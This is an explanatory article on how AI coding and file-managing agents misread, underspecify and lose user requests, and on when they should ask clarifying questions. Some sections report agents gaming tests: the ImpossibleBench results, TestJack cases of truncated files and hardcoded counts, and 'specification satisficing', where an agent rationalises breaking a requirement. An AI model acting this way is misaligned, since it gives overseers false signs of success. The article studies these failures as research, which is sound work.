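- Three were disappointed that the system did not take up their changes, although four found that it followed plans faithfully. Users of deployed agents also report that agents leave plans they have approved.
- One noticed that the system was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

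Five participants wanted the system to ask more questions when a task was unclear. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which appears to describe the same sessions, adds that the participants worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with agents. A less experienced user might miss more. No participant did the tasks without plan approval, so the study cannot show how many errors approval prevents.

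### Asking about particular cases

To judge a plan, the manager has to imagine its consequences. He may find it easier to judge what should happen to one file. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, apply this idea to short programs. In their system, TiCoder, a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and gives each test a score:

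score = smaller group / larger group

The two groups are the candidate programs that pass the test and those that fail it. If 50 of 100 candidates pass, the score is 1, and either answer from the user eliminates 50. If 90 pass, the score is 0.11, and one of the answers would eliminate only 10. TiCoder shows the user the highest-scoring test and asks whether it matches what they want.

Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the elements two lists share. Given [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], some programs return [2, 2] and others return [2]. If the user rejects [2, 2], TiCoder drops the programs that keep duplicates.

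An agent could do something similar on the team drive by drafting several sorting scripts, running them on a copy of the file list and looking for files that the scripts treat differently. It might then ask, "This video dates from 2021, but Ben opened it last week. Should it move?" The manager's answer would help settle what he means by "old". If each answer ruled out half of the remaining readings, three answers would be enough to choose among the eight that context left open in the earlier example.

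Lahiri reports that in a study with 15 programmers, TiCoder raised the rate at which people correctly judged AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Participants also reported less mental effort. Fakhoury and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with four language models on two collections of Python problems. Within five questions, TiCoder raised *pass@1*, the share of problems that a system solves with a single attempt, by an average of about 46 percentage points. The answers to those questions came from the reference solution instead of a user, so they were all correct. Real users make mistakes, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to judge tests that need a complicated setup.

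The tests can also be wrong. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, the first proposed test matched what the user wanted for 61% of the problems in one collection. For 13%, none of the first ten did. Rejecting a wrong test still eliminates programs, but the user has to notice that it is wrong. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing two options, asking the developer a few targeted questions or having them approve every test, because each approval interrupts the developer but an unreviewed test may contain a wrong expectation.

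TiCoder also cannot ask about behavior that all its candidates share. If every script would move the footage of the client to whom the manager made a promise, the system will not ask whether to move it.

### Testing the specification

A formal specification needs testing too. Lahiri calls a specification *sound* if it accepts correct results and *complete* if it rejects incorrect ones. His method estimates soundness by checking whether the specification accepts all of a set of correct examples. It estimates completeness by altering each example and counting how many of the altered versions the specification rejects.

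Suppose the manager confirms that the agent should move a draft from 2020 but leave a signed contract from 2019 and a video that somebody edited last month. A first attempt at a rule might be "If the agent moves a file, nobody has changed the file for three years and it is not a contract." A second might replace "if" with "if and only if".

| Altered result | "If" | "If and only if" |
|---|---|---|
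| Agent moves nothing | Accepted | Rejected |
| Agent moves the draft and the contract | Rejected | Rejected |
| Agent moves the draft and the video | Rejected | Rejected |
| Agent moves only the video | Rejected | Rejected |

The first rule is sound, but it catches only three of the four errors, so its completeness score is 75%. The second catches all four and scores 100%. Lahiri found that a specification for the shared-elements problem was also incomplete, although expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, so an empty result would satisfy it.

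A score of 100% means only that the rule rejected these four altered results. None of them involved the promised footage, so the score would be the same whether or not the rule protected that footage. Lahiri accepts that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, and considers this the main obstacle to the approach.

Automatically written specifications can still find real errors. When researchers had language models write conditions that the results of Java functions should meet, those conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection. Much of the research that Lahiri surveys is his own or his colleagues', and most of it concerns self-contained functions. He lists software with side effects as an open problem, and almost everything an agent does to a shared drive is a side effect.

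### How much to write down

Even carefully written task descriptions leave things out. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks with descriptions and tests written from scratch. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 29 of the tasks as underspecified. The paper's system, TestJack, uses AI agents to examine solutions that passed the official tests and to write new tests for requirements the solutions may have missed. It keeps a new test only if the reference solution passes it. It calls a requirement ambiguous if the description does not state it and more than half of the models with passing solutions skipped it.

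One of the 29 tasks asked for a flag to show whether a text window was following the newest entries. All 30 solutions that TestJack examined set the flag to true whenever the window was at the bottom. The reference solution also required automatic scrolling to be on. Both readings fit the description, and Yao and colleagues say that one more sentence, with an example, would have made clear which was meant.

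The figure of 29 is approximate. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip a clear requirement because no test rewards meeting it, or because they all misread it the same way. The figure also comes from a reduced version of TestJack, which reuses tests across solutions. On DeepSWE, the full version confirmed only about half of the failures that the reduced one found. Yao and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the ambiguous requirements.

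Adding detail to a description also has drawbacks. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines tasks whose tests require a function name that the description never mentions, so a correct program that uses a different name fails. The researchers added varying amounts of detail from the reference solutions and tests to the descriptions of 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved.

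| Added to the description | DeepSeek V4 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| Names | 22.1% | 10.3% | 54.4% |
| Names, types, locations and how to call each function | 29.4% | 14.7% | 73.5% |
| The same, with a one-sentence description of each | 16.2% | 16.2% | 66.2% |
| The same, with a further paragraph on behaviour | 27.9% | 23.5% | 57.4% |

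The details in the third row helped all three models, while longer descriptions helped only MiniMax further. These results are not enough to conclude that long documents confuse the other two, because each model attempted each task only once, and DeepSeek solved 72.1% in another experiment with similar information in a different layout. The longer descriptions also revealed parts of the solution, which is a problem for a benchmark but not for a user who just wants working code.

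An over-specified request takes longer to write and leaves the manager less flexibility. If he insists that the agent move video to a folder called "Archive" on the same drive, the agent can't free any space without violating the instruction. A checker that looks for a folder with that exact name would also reject a good archive on another server.

### When the agent settles for less

An agent may know what a requirement means and still talk itself out of meeting it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, study cases in which an agent considers a choice that meets a requirement, then commits to one that does not, for a reason it finds acceptable. They call this *specification satisficing*, after the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. They distinguish four types of reason, which could all lead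 an agent to break the manager's rule about keeping signed contracts:

| Type of reason | How the agent might justify it |
|---|---|
| Reinterpretation | A contract in the recycle bin still counts as "kept" |
| Narrowed scope | Nobody will need contracts with former clients |
| Lowered standard | The last page of each contract, with the signatures, is enough |
| Perceived conflict | The drive cannot reach its storage target with the contracts on it |

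In one DeepSWE task, an agent had to repair the failed fields of a data record while "preserving" the fields that were already correct. It considered changing only the failed fields, but chose a method that could overwrite the others. In its reasoning, it called this method "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". Its program failed two of 69 tests. TestJack counts this task as underspecified, but probably because of a different requirement, since the description said to preserve the correct fields and the official tests covered this.

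Wang and Zhang's remedy, SATISFIX, interrupts the agent just before it writes code. It sends a message that appears to come from the task's writers, who may revise the task. The message asks which requirements the agent has concluded it could handle differently from the description, and why. Because the agent is being asked for advice on the description, it can report a choice without having to regard it as a mistake. SATISFIX then tells the agent that the message did not come from the task's writers and that the task has not changed. It asks the agent to list the alternatives to each reported choice, check them against the description and decide again.

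SATISFIX raised pass@1 by an average of 5.09 percentage points across three models on DeepSWE, and by an average of 7.06 points across five models on a hard subset of SWE-bench Pro. The subset has only 51 tasks, so the second gain amounts to an average of between three and four more solved tasks per model.

Comparisons on DeepSWE suggest that the adviser role matters. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the ordinary agent solved 44.25% of tasks and SATISFIX solved 50.22%. Another method, which splits the description into requirements and has the model check its work against each one, did no better than the ordinary agent, at 44.25%. The gain disappeared when Wang and Zhang removed the adviser role from SATISFIX and asked the agent directly, but they tested this in only one run.

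SATISFIX can also make things worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash reported three or more such choices in 36 tasks that it then reconsidered, and it solved 44.4% of these with SATISFIX, compared with 54.2% without it. Wang and Zhang suggest that an agent may struggle to rethink a plan that rests on many of these choices. In ordinary use, the system could show the report to the user instead, and the manager could reject "nobody will need contracts with former clients" in a few seconds.

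### Passing the tests and missing the aim

An agent can also pass the check without doing the job. If the only test is that the team drive holds less than 850 GB, an agent could pass by deleting the second half of every video.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures this tendency with versions of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so every pass involves cheating. Leading models at the time cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more. Impossible tasks are unusual, however, and the benchmark does not measure how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly.

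TestJack examined 4,487 solutions to ordinary tasks, mostly from leading models of 2026. Each had passed its benchmark's official tests, but 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. The share ranged from 7.6% to 53.6% across the five benchmarks. A language model made these judgements, but each one rests on a test that the reference solution passes and the agent's solution fails.

Many of these failures involve no trickery. In one task, an agent had to make a music server store each album's image files. Its program found the images but never created the database column for them, and the official tests checked only that it found them.

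Other cases look more deliberate. In one task, the official test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than another, and an agent cut off the end of the file until it was small enough, which left it invalid as a compressed file. In another, a program had to count the notes it could not move because of conflicts. The test contained one conflict, and the agent's program always reported one. Yao and colleagues do not claim to know whether the agent meant to game the test, partly because the task description mentions "one failure" in its example.

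### When the checker repeats the mistake

A rough calculation shows how much shared misreadings weaken a second model's check. Suppose the maker, the model that does the work, misreads 20% of requests, and so does the checker. If their errors are independent, both misread 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of requests. If the checker repeats 80% of the maker's misreadings, both misread 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%. Out of 100 requests:

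| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both understand the request | 64 | 76 |
| Only the maker misreads it | 16 | 4 |
| Only the checker misreads it | 16 | 4 |
| Both misread it | 4 | 16 |

A manager who judged the checker by how seldom it objected would choose the one in the second pair, even though that pair's agreed results are wrong more often. If the two models always make the same mistake when both are wrong, the second pair agrees on 92 requests and the first on only 68. About 17% of the second pair's agreed results are wrong, compared with 6% of the first pair's.

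These percentages are invented, and the true rate of shared misreadings depends on the models and the task. The 30 solutions that gave the scrolling flag the same meaning show that a shared reading can be very common, although that reading was reasonable.

The result is even worse if the checker sees only the written specification, because it then repeats every misreading the maker wrote down, and all 20% get through. A checker that also has the manager's original message can notice some of these errors. If the manager read each specification and caught half of the misreadings both models shared, the 16 undetected errors would fall to eight.

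## Deciding when to ask the user

The promise the manager made by phone isn't recorded in any file, so an agent will probably learn of it only if something prompts him to mention it, as a direct question might. But he gave the job to an agent to save time, and he would lose that time if it asked him about every detail.

### What a question is worth

An agent should ask when the expected loss that a question avoids exceeds the cost of asking:

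*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the agent has misread the request, *L* is the loss if it acts on the misreading, and *c* is the loss from asking. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has misread "old files", and that restoring the drive would take 300 minutes. Acting without asking would then lose 0.20 × 300 = 60 minutes on average. A question takes 5 minutes of the manager's time, so the agent should ask. If the agent would only move the files to another folder, and undoing that would take 10 minutes, acting would lose 2 minutes on average, so the agent should act without asking.

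The agent is equally unsure in both cases, but the break-even probability, *c*/*L*, is about 1.7% for the long repair and 50% for the short one. A backup can therefore be a good substitute for a question, since it reduces the loss without taking up the manager's time.

The calculation assumes that the answer always leads to the right reading, but the manager can misunderstand the question or not know the answer, and some models use correct answers badly. With a 40-minute repair, a question that always worked would avoid 8 minutes of expected loss and be worth asking. If it worked only half the time, it would avoid 4 minutes, which is too little to justify asking.

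The 5 minutes also don't cover every drawback of asking. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, state much the same rule for agents on long tasks and list three drawbacks: a question interrupts the user, it holds up the work until the answer arrives, and too many questions erode the user's trust. They don't try to combine all this into one formula.

Sometimes the agent can look the answer up. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) describes a software-repair system that first judges how well a user has described the problem. If the description is poor, one agent explores the code to clear up ambiguities before others write and check the repair. An agent working on the team drive could likewise find out whether the recycle bin counts towards the storage limit.

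An agent can also state its assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, counts this separately from asking and from failing to notice the gap. This approach suits a report because a reader who disagrees with the assumption loses only some time. On the drive, it works if the manager reads "I treated files unopened for three years as old" while he can still get the files back.

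### Why the probability is hard to obtain

The 20% above is invented, and a real agent has no obvious way to get such a number. A language model calculates a probability for each next word, but the probability of a sentence is not the probability that the user meant it. "Archive the videos" and "move the footage to storage" describe the same plan, yet a model can give them different probabilities. Many companies also don't reveal these probabilities to developers who use their models.

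A developer could run the model several times and see how often its plans differ. Doing this at every step multiplies the number of model runs and, like TiCoder, misses any misreading that all the plans share. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) concludes that the practical option for developers without access to a commercial model's internals is to have it output a confidence estimate in words or numbers.

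Models tend to overstate their confidence. In Matsnev's tests of GPT-5.1, the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the method and the tasks. He thinks the scores can still help rank runs by how likely they are to succeed, but that they should be corrected before anyone reads them as probabilities.

How much underestimating the chance of a misreading matters depends on the stakes. Suppose asking takes 5 minutes, and the agent puts the chance of a misreading at 5% when it is really 20%. The agent will still ask before risking a 300-minute repair, because its estimate of the expected loss is 15 minutes. It will not ask before risking a 40-minute repair, because it estimates an expected loss of only 2 minutes, but it should ask, since the true expected loss is 8 minutes.

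A separate model can also estimate the risk. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026), a small model reads a coding agent's steps and scores how likely the agent's next action is to fail. Using this score to decide whether to run the action reduced the rate of failed calls by 6 to 8 percentage points. However, an action counts as failed only if its code does not execute successfully, so a script that runs without error but deletes the wrong contracts would not count as a failure.

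### Measuring what an answer would reveal

Even an agent that knows it should ask has to choose a question. One approach measures uncertainty about the user's goal, *G*, by its *entropy*:

*H*(*G*) = −Σ *P*(*g*) log₂ *P*(*g*)

The *expected information gain* of a question *Q* is the amount by which the answer, *A*, reduces entropy on average:

EIG(*Q*) = *H*(*G*) − E[*H*(*G* | *Q*, *A*)]

After the agent had consulted the company's policies, eight readings of the manager's request remained. If they are equally likely, their entropy is 3 bits. Asking "Does 'old' mean not changed for three years, or not opened?" gains 1 bit of information, because either answer leaves four readings. Describing one of the eight in full and asking "Is this what you want?" gains only about 0.54 bits on average, because he will probably say no, which leaves seven.

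Information gain doesn't measure the harm a wrong guess could do. An agent gains 1 bit by asking whether it may empty the recycle bin and 1 bit by asking whether it may archive the party photographs, but a wrong guess about the bin can permanently destroy files. If the agent has time for only one question, it should ask about the bin.

For open-ended goals, nobody can calculate the expected gain exactly, because that would require considering every possible goal and every possible answer. Deng and colleagues approximate it with the change in the probability of the user's true goal, which they used to train their clarifier. They also tried other ways of training the same small model. The table gives results for one customer-service agent, averaged over shopping and airline tasks.

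| Clarifier | Tasks completed | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer only | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 17.8% | 1.3 |

Questions that another model rated highly did not help overall. The differences are small, however. The best clarifier's advantage over no clarifier was about two of the 115 shopping tasks and two of the 50 airline tasks. Across all five agents in the study, the best clarifier added an average of only 0.3 steps per task.

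The clarifier decides whether to ask the user a question only after the agent has used a tool and received the result. This works when a failed search shows that the customer left out an order number, but a question comes too late if the agent's first command empties a folder.

### Separating an unclear request from a difficult task

An agent may be unsure because the task is hard or because the request is unclear, and a question to the user usually helps only with the second problem. A single confidence score mixes the two. Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step. Before choosing an action, it states its *request uncertainty*, *u*:

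- 0 if the request settles every relevant detail
- 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference
- 1 if critical details are missing

It then chooses an action and states its confidence that the action will help. If *u* ≥ 0.5, it must ask.

Matsnev tested this on simulated shopping and household tasks and removed information from half of them. "Black" or "leather" might disappear from a shopping request, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". He scored the agents with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of the tasks where the agent asked that were really unclear, and *recall*, the share of unclear tasks where it asked:

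F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The averages below cover five models. The last row is calculated for an agent that always asks, which has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One score, which the agent can look back on | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.46 | 0.68 |
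| Asking every time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the scores helped a lot, but F1 was still lower than for asking every time in one setting and about equal in the other. Accuracy is a fairer comparison because F1 ignores correct decisions not to ask. With separate scores, the agents chose correctly about 68% of the time on household tasks, compared with 50% for asking every time, and about 49% of the time on shopping tasks.

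The models also responded very differently to the same instructions. Of the household tasks GPT-5.1 asked about, 94% were unclear, but it missed just over half of the unclear tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp caught 93% of the unclear tasks, but 41% of the tasks it asked about were already clear. A threshold for asking that suits one model may therefore not suit another. The threshold should also depend on the task, because under the decision rule an agent needs much less doubt to justify asking about contracts than about temporary files.

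When agents reported two scores instead of one, average task success across all the models and benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%. In the runs that went wrong, Matsnev saw agents reason at length about whether the request was clear and then only briefly about the action. He would prefer to train this judgement into the model, and cites *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), which raised a small model's accuracy on clarification from 36.5% to 65.2%. Alternatively, a different module could make this judgement.

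### Agents that did not ask

In early tests, agents seldom asked the user questions. For *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 well-described software issues, often removing error messages and code. They compared three conditions, in which the agent saw the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version with a simulated user who had the full issue and could answer questions.

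Asking questions improved results by up to 74% over working from the short version alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. But the agents did not ask questions by default, so Vijayvargiya and her co-authors had to require them to ask in this experiment. The improvement therefore shows how useful the answers were, but not how well the agents judge when to ask. In a separate test of that judgement, only two of the six models were notably good at telling short issues from full ones: Claude Sonnet 4, with 89% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 84%.

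Some questions were unnecessary because an agent can work out the answer from the code. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, and DeepSeek-v2 and Llama obtained these locations from the user in about 30% of issues, compared with 12% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes got the location from the user and then searched the code for it anyway.

### Removing one fact at a time

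All of those models are now old, and shortening an issue removes many details at once. Pu and colleagues took more control over what was missing. In LHAW, published in February 2026, a language model splits a task description into separate pieces of information. It labels each as part of the goal, a constraint, an input or the context, and scores it from 0 to 1 on how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it:

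priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If the manager's request had named the folder to clear, that name might score 1 for criticality and 0 for guessability, giving a priority of 1. A less important detail that the agent could partly guess, such as a file format, would score 0.5 on both, giving a priority of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The pipeline then deletes one or two pieces, and agents attempt what is left to show whether the deletion mattered. Of the 285 incomplete tasks in the final collection, the agents failed 121 every time, had varying results on 94, and reliably filled the gap themselves in 70, where asking would waste the user's time.

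The table shows results on the tasks that involve many different tools. Each figure is the percentage of tasks that a model completed at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full request | One piece removed | With questions | Two pieces removed | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
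| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

The three models scored 100 because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that those models could complete. When two pieces of information were missing, asking questions recovered between half and about two-thirds of the lost performance. GPT-5.2 asked too often, and the Gemini models asked too rarely.

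Vague wording could be harder to handle than a missing detail. When the pipeline replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail sometimes made the gap obvious. Results were similar on *ClarEval* (2026), a test based on short programming problems. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for software developers, agents that asked nothing solved 6.7% of ClarEval's problems when a term was vague and 9.8% when the goal was missing. The manager's "old files" is vague in the same way, since it reads like a complete instruction.

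### Questions that users can answer

A clarifying question helps only if it is relevant and the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied both requirements and then trained CLARITI, a small model that asks questions on behalf of a separate coding agent. CLARITI asks all its questions before the agent starts work.

Removing different kinds of information from software issues cut the agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar details were most strongly associated with success, ahead of descriptions of what the software should do, but the estimates were too uncertain to rank them firmly. One possible reason is that the agent can use an error message to work out where to look.

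They then compared questions whose answers appeared in the original issue with those whose answers did not. A user can reasonably say which web address appears in an error message, but is unlikely to know "the internal state of the cache manager". The manager can say whether anyone still uses last year's project folder, but not which compression setting the archive server should apply. Asking more questions often did not improve performance or made it worse, because irrelevant answers filled the agent's context.

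CLARITI's training rewarded questions that were both relevant and answerable. The coding agent then resolved 36.80% of unclear issues after an average of 3.0 questions, about 88% of the rate it achieved with complete issues. When GPT-5 wrote the questions, the agent needed an average of 5.1 to reach the same rate. Every issue in the experiment lacked some information, so the result is evidence about which questions to ask but provides little evidence about when not to ask. The original issue is also only a rough guide to what its author knew.

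### Giving the decision to a separate agent

CLARITI's questions come from a separate module, but the study did not compare that arrangement with a single agent. *Ask or Assume?* (2026), by Edwards and Schuster, made that comparison. In its modular system, one agent reads the record of the work and looks for missing information, while another explores and edits the code. In the single-agent version, the coding agent is told at every turn to check for missing information and ask if necessary. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 500 software issues with details removed.

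| Arrangement | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No questions | 54.8% |
| One agent that codes and decides when to ask | 61.2% |
| Separate agent to detect missing information | 69.4% |
| One agent, told the issue is incomplete and required to ask first | 70.4% |
| Full issue | 70.8% |

The design with a separate detector resolved 41 more issues than the single agent, which is direct evidence for a modular design. The same model filled both roles, and this is encouraging because it might have been expected to miss the same gaps twice. The result also fits Matsnev's observation that agents do worse when they must judge a request and carry it out at the same time. However, a second agent uses extra computation, which may explain some of the gain, since none of the other arrangements gave a single agent the same amount.

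The detector also chose sensibly, asking about issues where questions could help. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* reports that the modular system asked about 68.8% of the issues. It resolved 76.9% of the 156 it didn't ask about, almost exactly the same share as the agent without questions resolved. The published figures imply that the agent without questions resolved about 44% of the other 344, compared with 66% for the modular system.

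Timing may explain part of the difference. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, after it had committed to an approach, while the modular system asked 85% in the early and middle stages. An agent can still correct a program after a late answer, but on the team drive the files may already be gone.

A single agent that was required to ask questions did slightly better than the modular system. If a developer knows that every request will be incomplete, a rule to ask first is simpler and works as well. But some real requests are complete, and the rule would bother users whose instructions were already clear. Apart from the final comparison, the test contained only incomplete issues, so the modular system's results don't reflect the benefit of avoiding unnecessary questions.

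### Simulated users and real ones

The users in these experiments are unusually helpful programs that reply at once, have the full task description and never lose patience. In Matsnev's tests, any question to the user reveals the entire original request, so a foolish question works as well as the right one. ClarEval's simulated user looks for set keywords in the question. The one used by Pu and colleagues answers only questions about the missing information and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement.

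The simulated user's behavior affects what a model learns as well as how it scores. Deng and colleagues found that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any question, the clarifier can earn its reward with generic questions. They trained it with a stricter simulated user that reveals information only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

Scale Labs based the simulated user in its SWE-Interact test on studies of real conversations with coding agents. This user starts with a vague request, looks at the agent's work, and adds requirements and corrections along the way. The best models solved roughly half of the tasks when they received all the requirements at once, but only a quarter in conversation. Unasked questions explain only part of this drop, because the agents also had to revise their own work.

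A real manager might be in a meeting and take 40 minutes to reply. If a minute of delay is as bad as a minute of his own time, asking is equivalent to losing 45 minutes instead of 5. Asking is still worthwhile if it is certain to prevent an expected loss of 60 minutes. If the answer would settle the matter only half the time, it prevents an expected loss of 30 minutes, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. The agent could then do the parts that don't depend on his answer, such as listing the largest files, and leave the rest until he replies.

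The success rate also doesn't show how much work the user does. When Edwards and Schuster ran their modular system with Kimi K2.6, an open model, it resolved 69.4% of issues, the same share as with Claude. But with Kimi the system asked questions on 87% of the issues, averaging 8.7 on each of those, while with Claude it asked on 69%, averaging 3.1. Over 500 issues, that comes to about 3,800 questions with Kimi and 1,050 with Claude.

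Some newer tests penalise unnecessary questions. *HiL Bench* gives the example of an agent that asks 50 questions to find four of a task's five missing facts. It has found 80% of what it needed, but only 8% of its questions were useful, so its F1 score is 14.5%. Finding the same four facts with four questions would have scored 89%. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to clarify, reports both how often an agent asks about vague requests and how often it judges requests correctly overall. Its own agent asked about 85.6% of the vague requests and was right about 84% of all requests. Some other methods asked at a similar rate but were much less accurate.

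Even these scores count every question as the same burden on the user. The manager can answer "May I empty the recycle bin?" in a second, but he might need an afternoon to answer "What is your policy on old files?"

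## Passing work between agents without losing the request

An answer from the manager helps only if it reaches the part of the system that moves the files. Suppose the agent asks him about old video, and he replies, "Archive it, but leave the Harlow interviews where they are. I promised her last week that we'd keep them." The agent now has a fact that no file recorded, but the system can still lose it, because it may restate the request several times before acting on it.

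### How a constraint disappears

In a *hand-off*, one agent, module or session passes a task, or a summary of it, to another. The user's message goes to a planner, which writes instructions for a *sub-agent*, an agent that works for another agent. If the work runs long, the harness may replace the history with a summary, a step developers call *compaction*. When the session ends, the agent leaves notes for the next session.

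*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical arrangement in which a person supplies the task, answers questions and approves actions, while the agents exchange information among themselves. A sub-agent may therefore never see the person's own words.

| Hand-off | What the next reader receives |
|---|---|
| Manager to planner | "Archive it, but leave the Harlow interviews where they are. I promised her last week that we'd keep them." |
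| Planner to sub-agent | "Archive video that nobody has opened for a year, except client footage we need to keep." |
| History to summary | "Archiving old video, some client footage excluded. 96 of 140 files done." |
| One session to the next | "44 old video files still to clear." |

Each version is a fair summary of the one above it. But the sub-agent cannot tell which client footage to keep, and the last note omits the requirement to keep any of it. If the archive server runs out of space, an agent in the new session could delete the interviews without violating any instruction it has seen.

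*AgentAsk*, a study that *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) summarises, sorts hand-off failures into data gaps, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gaps. At least two of these affect the manager's request. "The Harlow interviews" becomes "client footage we need to keep", which is referential drift, and the last note omits the limit, which is a data gap.

### Ten hand-offs

If each of ten hand-offs keeps a constraint with independent probability 0.97, the probability that it survives all ten is:

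0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

A system that seems reliable at every step therefore loses the constraint about a quarter of the time. The manager's original request left out at least six constraints. If he stated all six, and the system kept or lost each one independently, all six would survive only about 16% of the time (0.97⁶⁰).

Real hand-offs are unlikely to be independent, because some constraints are easier to drop than others. Suppose half of the constraints always survive a hand-off and each of the other half survives with probability 0.94, so the average is still 0.97. After ten hand-offs, each constraint in the second group has only a 54% chance of remaining. The promise about the interviews is probably one of those easier to drop, because it reads like an aside.

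The same model may also write every summary and make the same choice each time. If it always keeps a sentence that it kept once, a constraint has a 0.97 probability of surviving all ten hand-offs, the same as its probability of surviving the first. If the model classifies promises to clients as small talk and omits them, a constraint that comes from such a promise is lost at the first hand-off.

Later agents may not notice the loss. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline whose later stages gave a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. In another case, agents that criticised each other's forecasts abandoned a correct minority view. An agent that still remembers the interviews could be led to drop its objection in the same way.

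Suppose instead that all ten agents read the manager's message directly from a fixed record, and each has an independent 3% chance of overlooking the constraint. The tenth agent's chance of missing it then doesn't depend on how many agents came before. If only the tenth agent can delete files, the risk to the interviews falls from 26% to 3%.

If all ten agents can delete files, the probability that all of them apply the constraint is still 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. The record prevents one agent's oversight from spreading to the rest, so the average number of agents working without the constraint falls from 1.5 to 0.3. But one deletion is enough to violate the constraint. An error in the record also reaches all ten agents.

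### When the words are still there

A model can also fail to use an instruction that is still in its context. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. For example, one mathematics problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages supply the other facts.

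A language model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the request per turn. The conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the user had nothing left to reveal. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents.

On average, models performed 39% worse when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at the start. Rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1% of their original performance. Splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to lower performance.

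The models became much less consistent. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad ones (the 10th percentile). Scores in the good runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the facts and then relied on their own wrong answers. They also gave too little weight to the middle of the conversation, where a manager might well mention a promise to a client.

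Laban and colleagues then tested whether repeating the user's words would help. The table shows average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece at a time | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated each turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |
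| One piece at a time, with all of them repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

By these figures, repeating the earlier pieces each turn recovered about 31% of the drop for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Repeating everything at the end worked better, but in real use there is no way to tell in advance which of the user's messages will be the last.

The second and last rows suggest that a hand-off can even help. In both, the model ends up with all the pieces in one message, but it scores 14 to 18 points lower when that message follows a long conversation containing its own mistakes. A new agent that receives all the manager's messages together may therefore do better than the one he has been talking to.

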